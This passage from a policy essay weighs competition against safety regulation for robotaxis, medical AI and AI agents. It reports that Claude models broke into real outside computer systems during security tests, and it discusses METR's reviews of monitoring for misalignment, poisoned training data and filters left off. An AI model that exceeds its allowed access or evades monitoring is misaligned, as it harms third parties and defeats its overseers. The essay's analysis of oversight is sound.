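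With one shared system, though, an update can correct a fault in every car within days or weeks, while with ten systems a regulator might have to find and correct ten different faults. *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests another benefit of independent development, which is that engineers could eventually combine separately built systems in one vehicle so that one catches the other's mistakes.

Software agents can spread a fault even more widely, since one model may serve customers in many industries. Vipra and Korinek warn that businesses could inherit a model's errors without noticing, and that an attacker who tampered with its training data could affect every business that uses the model. The developer could also cut off customers whose businesses depend on the model.

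A safeguard can also fail across a whole company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors exchanged 133 million messages with Anthropic's models over eleven months, about 400,000 a day, without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The information came from Anthropic's own risk report.

### What METR could see

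METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can learn when a company chooses to cooperate. Anthropic both builds models and uses them as agents in its own work. Part of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues there that the risk of catastrophe is low, claiming for example that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that known forms of misalignment should do little harm.

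Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

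The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

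Outsiders with only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The reviewers saw more, but they still relied on what Anthropic had written about itself. They were like a car regulator who can read a company's full crash analysis but not the vehicle logs.

METR had been able to ask for more information in 2025, when it reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude models. It received redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. When a company decides how much access to give an outside reviewer, that access can shrink from one year to the next.

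Anthropic has since offered evaluators much more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Boero reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes under the new arrangement.

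The first results appeared in November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A monopolist would have no rivals to keep secrets from, so in this respect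 competition made public oversight harder.

Outside review can also uncover things that a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search for such cases grew:

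- The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, and found the three incidents.
- In August staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR when they noticed a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
- Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, about 2% of them, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found no other incidents as serious as the first four.

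Few small firms would have 481 million transcripts to search. But somebody has to look in the right part of a large dataset to find a rare fault. The final search also relied on Anthropic's own model, and outsiders would want to check its results against a sample of transcripts that people had read.

In September, before the new access began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small to act as a check on it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

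METR's criticisms show that it can disagree with Anthropic in public. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because California could suspend Cruise against its will, while METR can only publish its views. Publishing them has had some influence. After METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic planned changes to the public version, and METR updated its review to account for them.

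### When regulators depend on the firm

Vipra and Korinek expect concentration to make regulatory capture more likely, because each firm has more money at stake in the rules. They also warn that a few builders could agree to test each other's models leniently, though they knew of no such agreement.

Anthropic, one large builder, tried to influence the rules by sharing a draft federal AI bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, objected that the draft seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. He also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood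 as a result of the setup error rather than of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better. He pointed out that the company had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Lobbying alone does not prove capture, and Anthropic has lobbied for some rules that bind it. But an agency that gets most of its knowledge of a technology from the company it regulates will find it hard to tell whether that company's proposals are helpful or self-serving.

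Dependence on a service could also make a regulator reluctant to stop it. When California suspended Cruise, passengers in San Francisco could still take a Waymo. If California suspended Waymo today, it would have no paid driverless rides. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. The work-zone incidents it cited had happened on freeways, so the narrower order fitted the problem and isn't clear evidence of reluctance.

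Texas did not yet require driverless companies to have state authorisation, so local officials in Austin could ask Waymo to stop but had little power to make it. The Austin case therefore doesn't prove that officials hesitated, either. For now, people can also use ordinary taxis, buses and their own cars if robotaxis stop running. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that a dominant company would gain much more power if robotaxis displaced those alternatives.

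### Too small to reveal a fault

Having many small deployers creates a different problem, because each may handle too few patients or trips to notice a fault. Suppose a medical program is expected to seriously harm one patient in 100,000, but a fault raises the rate to one in 10,000. A deployer with a million patients would expect 100 cases of serious harm instead of ten, and would almost certainly notice. A deployer with 1,000 patients would expect 0.1 cases, and would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

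If 1,000 small makers' programs all had the same fault, a regulator that pooled their reports would see about 100 cases instead of the expected 10 and could investigate. If only one program had the fault, the expected total would rise only to 10.09, and the regulator could not distinguish the faulty program from the safe ones.

Recalls of medical AI fit this account. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, examined 950 FDA-authorised devices. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices whose makers had not reported testing them on patients were more likely to be recalled.

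Companies listed on a stock exchange made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Per device, they had at least eight times as many recalls as private companies. Their products may be worse, perhaps because investors press them to launch early. Listed companies also tend to have more customers, so more people can find and report faults. They accounted for nearly 99% of the units recalled, which suggests their products were much more widely used. A small maker with no recalls may therefore have a safe product or too few users to reveal a problem. To tell which, a regulator would need to know how many patients each device had served, and the FDA's list of authorised devices does not include that.

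Autonomous use makes faults harder to see, because it removes the clinician who might have noticed them. Suppose a clinic screens 1,250 people a year for diabetic eye disease and 125 of them have it. At the sensitivity IDx-DR showed in its trial, the program would miss about 16 of the 125. If a new camera or software update cut its sensitivity by ten percentage points, it would miss about 29. The clinic would not see the extra 13, because people the program clears do not go on to a specialist. It might notice only a slight fall in referrals, which could also happen by chance.

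A large maker could detect the change by having specialists examine a random sample of cleared patients from all its clinics. If 9% of people have the disease and the program's sensitivity falls from 87% to 77%, the share of cleared patients who have the disease rises from about 1.4% to 2.4%, assuming specificity stays at 91%. Reliably telling those rates apart requires a sample of about 2,000 cleared patients. That is a modest study for a maker with 1,000 clinics, but it is more patients than one clinic screens in a year.

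## Rules that raise or lower the cost of proving safety

One clinic cannot check 2,000 cleared patients a year, and 50 cars cannot drive 275 million miles. A regulator who wants small firms in the market can either lower the standard for them or keep it and change who pays for the evidence.

Take the $10 billion market used earlier. Suppose each firm needs $20 million for depots, permits and staff, and proving a system safe costs another $200 million. The reasoning behind the square-root formula gives these results:

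| Who pays the $200 million | Firms | Effect on the first firm |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm separately | 6 | It pays the same as its rivals |
| The first firm, while the others use its evidence free | 22 | It loses about $199 million unless it earned the money before they arrived |
| All firms in equal shares | 17 | It recovers most of what it spent |

With equal shares, each of the 17 firms pays about $32 million in total and earns about $35 million. The safety standard is the same in all three rows. The calculation assumes that one firm's evidence also applies to its rivals' systems, which is largely true if the firms license the same software and much less true if they wrote their own.

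### California's staged permits

California finalised new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the company to carry members of the public during testing but not to charge them, so investors have to pay for the testing.

Some of the fixed costs are small. The first testing permit costs $3,600 for up to ten cars and $50 for each additional ten, so a fleet of 50 costs $3,800. The company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

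Other fixed costs are higher per car for a small fleet. To test without drivers, a company must set up a telephone line for the emergency services and answer calls within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road. Keeping one person on duty around the clock at $30 an hour costs about $263,000 a year, or $5,300 per car for a fleet of 50. A fleet of 4,000 would need more people, but not 80 times as many.

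The safety case covers 14 subjects, including maintenance, cybersecurity and remote assistance. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be long and highly technical. The DMV also chose not to prescribe one safety standard, since the industry has several. This flexibility gives a small firm some freedom, but makes it harder to know how much evidence is enough. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules forbid "unreasonable risk" without defining it. Firms that have already been through the process can probably judge better what the DMV will accept.

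Companies may have to bear some of the costs of proving safety again when they change their service. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with a deployment permit must drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case before making certain changes. It can use simulation to support the updated safety case, but simulated miles don't count toward the 25,000.

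In California, truck developers can count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states toward the 500,000 required for each stage. Aurora's 440,000 miles could already cover most of the driverless stage, if its routes are similar enough and it supplies the right reports. Robotaxi companies get no such credit, so even one with a good record in Las Vegas starts with zero miles in California.

The permits go to the manufacturer of the driving technology, which can be a firm that installs its system in another company's cars. A taxi company that buys finished cars may therefore be able to rely on that manufacturer's permit, but it must still meet the CPUC's separate requirements for passenger services.

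The California DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Waymo's freeway ban in November was a limit on location. A limit on fleet size could let a small operator stay on the road while the DMV investigated a problem.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

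Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The draft standard in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) would require a vehicle to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than the human average in Waymo's comparison.

The department proposes to judge cars mainly by how they control their speed and direction, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, treat other road users and adapt to conditions. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers. Fleet size doesn't affect such a test, but a test drive reveals little about failures that happen once in a million miles. A planned United Nations regulation on driving systems would help fill that gap by requiring a safety case, a safety management system and a review of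 the company's test methods. If countries adopt it, it should take effect in early 2027.

The Department for Transport considered a higher standard but rejected it because nobody had defined one that regulators could measure, and it would have added British requirements to the international ones. The department argues that shared standards lower the cost of entering a market. Respondents quoted in its *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses and next steps* also expected international alignment to reduce duplicate demands for evidence. Small firms would gain most, because they have fewer cars over which to spread the cost of a second set of tests.

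A company must also take legal responsibility for how each car drives, and have enough money to update its software and pay any penalties. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) suggests adjusting this financial test to the size of the deployment. A small firm might pass with an overdraft or insurance instead of cash reserves.

The consultation on the draft standard closed on September 9, 2026, and the full system should start in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. An interim permit for driverless passenger services has been available since May 15. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed the permit's first stage by early September. Uber and Wayve launched there under ordinary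 private hire rules, with a licensed driver in every car. Their trial can use up to 15 cars for a year, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). This assisted deployment shows that a firm can start small, but not that it can afford to prove its cars safe without a driver.

### Type approval with a cap

*Regulating Robotaxis* explains that European countries approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In 2022 the EU opened type approval to fully automated driving systems, but only in small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Britain inherited a similar limit for cars and vans from EU law. Britain also has a separate route for even smaller series, limited to 250 or 500 vehicles depending on the category.

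The cost of approval is mostly fixed, because a manufacturer has to test and document a vehicle type whether it builds 50 vehicles or 1,500. If approval cost $50 million, a firm with 50 cars would pay $1 million per car and one with 1,500 would pay about $33,000. Without a cap on vehicle numbers, a firm with 20,000 cars would pay $2,500 per car. A cap therefore limits a large firm's cost advantage as well as the harm from an undiscovered fault. It also makes engineering costs harder for any firm to recover.

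### Reporting after launch

The US Standing General Order, which began in 2021 and was in its third version by May 2026, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. It does not set a reliability threshold that vehicles must meet before launch. Companies need staff and software to file the reports, but the work grows with the number of crashes, so the requirement is unlikely to keep small firms out. Because this evidence comes from crashes that have already happened, some of the harm involved in producing it falls on the public.

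Federal permission matters more for unusual vehicles, such as Zoox's. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review companies' safety processes.

According to Covington, leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn California's rules, and some of the design requirements may conflict with federal authority. A single national standard would spare a small firm from proving the same thing in several states. But if that standard required little more than crash reporting, it would also remove the strictest check that American robotaxis now face.

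### Ways to share the evidence

A public scenario library is a collection of dangerous situations that any developer can use for testing. The University of Warwick helps run one called Safety Pool. A small firm can use such a library to test its software on situations that its own cars would rarely encounter.

A firm has less reason to search for rare situations if its rivals get the results free. A regulator could let it keep each discovery secret for a year, but its rivals' cars would then drive for that year without the fix. Developers can also tune their software to a published library of scenarios. If a car passed 99% of 1,000 public scenarios but only 85% of 200 comparable ones that the regulator had kept secret, its developer had probably tuned it to the public set.

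Pooled incident data help newcomers learn which failures happen and how often. California now collects mileage as well as reports of crashes, hard braking, system failures and cars stuck in traffic lanes. If it publishes the mileage, outsiders could calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals there. It has stopped collecting reports of disengagements, the times a car left autonomous mode, because many disengagements were routine and the reports gave little insight into safety.

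Pooling crash reports reveals less of the leading company's work than sharing a scenario library does, because a crash report need not explain how the engineers fixed the fault. But a company that reports every failure may look less safe than one that reports only the obvious ones. A newcomer might also claim credit for a low average crash rate that other companies' cars achieved.

Independent test bodies spread the cost of equipment. If 25 firms shared a test track and a reliable simulator that together cost $50 million, each would pay $2 million. In its response to the British government, the law firm DAC Beachcroft recommended third-party evaluations as evidence and said independent verification could increase regulators' confidence. California's DMV may consult outside experts on safety cases. Companies worried about their secrets, and the DMV replied that confidentiality terms in the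 experts' contracts would address this.

A firm that built its own simulator would lose some of its advantage, but it would not have to give its data to rivals. The bigger danger is a bad test. A testing body funded by fees has a reason to pass its customers, and all the firms could miss the same hazard if its tests leave it out.

Regulators can also let a firm rely on evidence from an earlier product, as the FDA does when it compares a new medical device with an earlier one, called a predicate. Small losses in performance can then add up. If each new device detected 2% fewer cases than its predicate, sensitivity would fall from 87% to 71% after ten steps. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every new device with the original.

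Under American pesticide law, for 15 years after a firm submits safety data, later applicants who rely on the data must offer to compensate that firm. A similar rule for driving systems would come close to the equal shares in the first table, but the first firm would still have to raise the whole sum without knowing whether later applicants would cover part of it.

### Fifty cars under different rules

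Suppose a firm has 50 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week. Test driving costs $2 a mile, and preparing a safety case takes ten engineers two years at $250,000 a year each.

| Rule | Needed before the first fare | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles, California's minimum | 2 weeks and $200,000 | An injury crash rate above eight times the human one |
| 275 million miles | 106 years and $550 million | A death rate above the human one |
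| Safety case with pooled data | 2 years and $5 million, plus test fees | More than one serious crash per 20 million miles, if the tests cover every danger |
| Capped launch with insurance | Basic tests and a policy costing $3.3 million a year | Very little |

California's minimum is cheap to meet because it proves little about safety. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Cars with four times that rate would still have a 22% chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash. The safety case therefore has to provide nearly all the assurance that the cars are safe.

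Pooled data could replace most of the driving. The calculation for the safety case goes as follows:

- Pooled records show that a car meets a situation that could cause a serious crash about once every 20,000 miles (an invented rate).
- A test body picks 3,000 of these situations at random, and the firm's software handles them all.
- By the rule of three, the software mishandles fewer than one in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
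- It should therefore have a serious crash at most once every 20 million miles. Human drivers have one about every 4.7 million.

To show the same thing by driving, the firm would need 60 million miles without a serious crash, which would take 23 years. But the simulation result depends on a complete library and an accurate simulator. If the library were missing 5% of dangerous situations, and the car mishandled one in ten of those, those failures alone would cause a serious crash every four million miles, making the car more dangerous than a human driver even though it had passed the test.

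Under a capped launch, the regulator accepts weak evidence at first and limits the possible harm. Suppose the cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers. In four weeks, the 50 cars would have about 7.5 injury crashes, compared with 0.75 for human drivers, and the regulator could stop them. By then they would have had 0.4 serious crashes on average, compared with 34 for a fleet of 4,000 such cars.

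A smaller defect would take longer to find. If the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about 20 injury crashes a year instead of 10, and the regulator might need most of a year to be sure.

If an average serious crash costs $2 million and the insurer, lacking evidence, expects such crashes at three times the human rate, insurance adds almost $10 to each ride for cars as busy as Waymo's. The premium should fall if the record is good, and fares help pay for the evidence the firm needs before it can expand. A small firm can therefore meet a strict standard in stages, if the regulator doesn't raise the cap until the evidence is in.

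### Which of these tools exist for software agents

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, applies stricter rules to high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants. A company that sells an agent for such a use must show before the sale that the agent meets the Act's requirements, usually through its own assessment, and must also report serious incidents. The Act gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are trials under official supervision.

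Utah's pilot with Doctronic works like a staged permit, since doctors check the program's early prescription renewals. Independent testing is mostly voluntary, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed having state-approved private bodies certify AI systems.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets a minimum number of test runs, limits how many agents a firm may deploy or requires insurance. Neither law creates a public library of agents' failures for other firms to test against. These gaps matter little to a shop that automates refunds, because it can afford its own tests. A shared library would help more with high-stakes work, which needs far more test runs. The library's managers would have to keep part of it secret, or builders could train their models on the answers.

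### The dispute over strict rules

Critics say strict rules protect companies that can already afford to comply. Companies told California's DMV that the safety case it required went further than the industry's definition, and the DMV rejected the objection. In Britain, industry respondents said that a standard above careful and competent driving was unrealistic. But large firms can benefit from strict rules if rising standards keep rivals out, as in Pham and VanHoose's theory.

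Others think the rules are too weak. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it, several because they wanted a more ambitious one. The Teamsters union, which has truck drivers' jobs to protect as well as safety concerns, has promised to challenge California's new rules in court.

A ban clearly keeps firms out. Driverless trucking advanced in Texas while California effectively barred it (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The evidence on robotaxis is less clear, because Texas has looser rules than California but attracted only a few more operators. Strict permits also do not guarantee safety, since Cruise had every permit it needed when its car dragged a pedestrian.

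*Regulating Robotaxis* recommends open entry, a ban on contracts that lock customers in, and apps that let riders choose between competing networks. These measures would help small firms find riders without weakening any safety test, but a newcomer would still have to pay for its own proof of safety. In the example at the start of this section, a regulator who halved the proof required would make room for nine firms instead of six. Sharing the cost of the full proof would make room for 17, but only if the regulator checked that the evidence applied to each firm's system.
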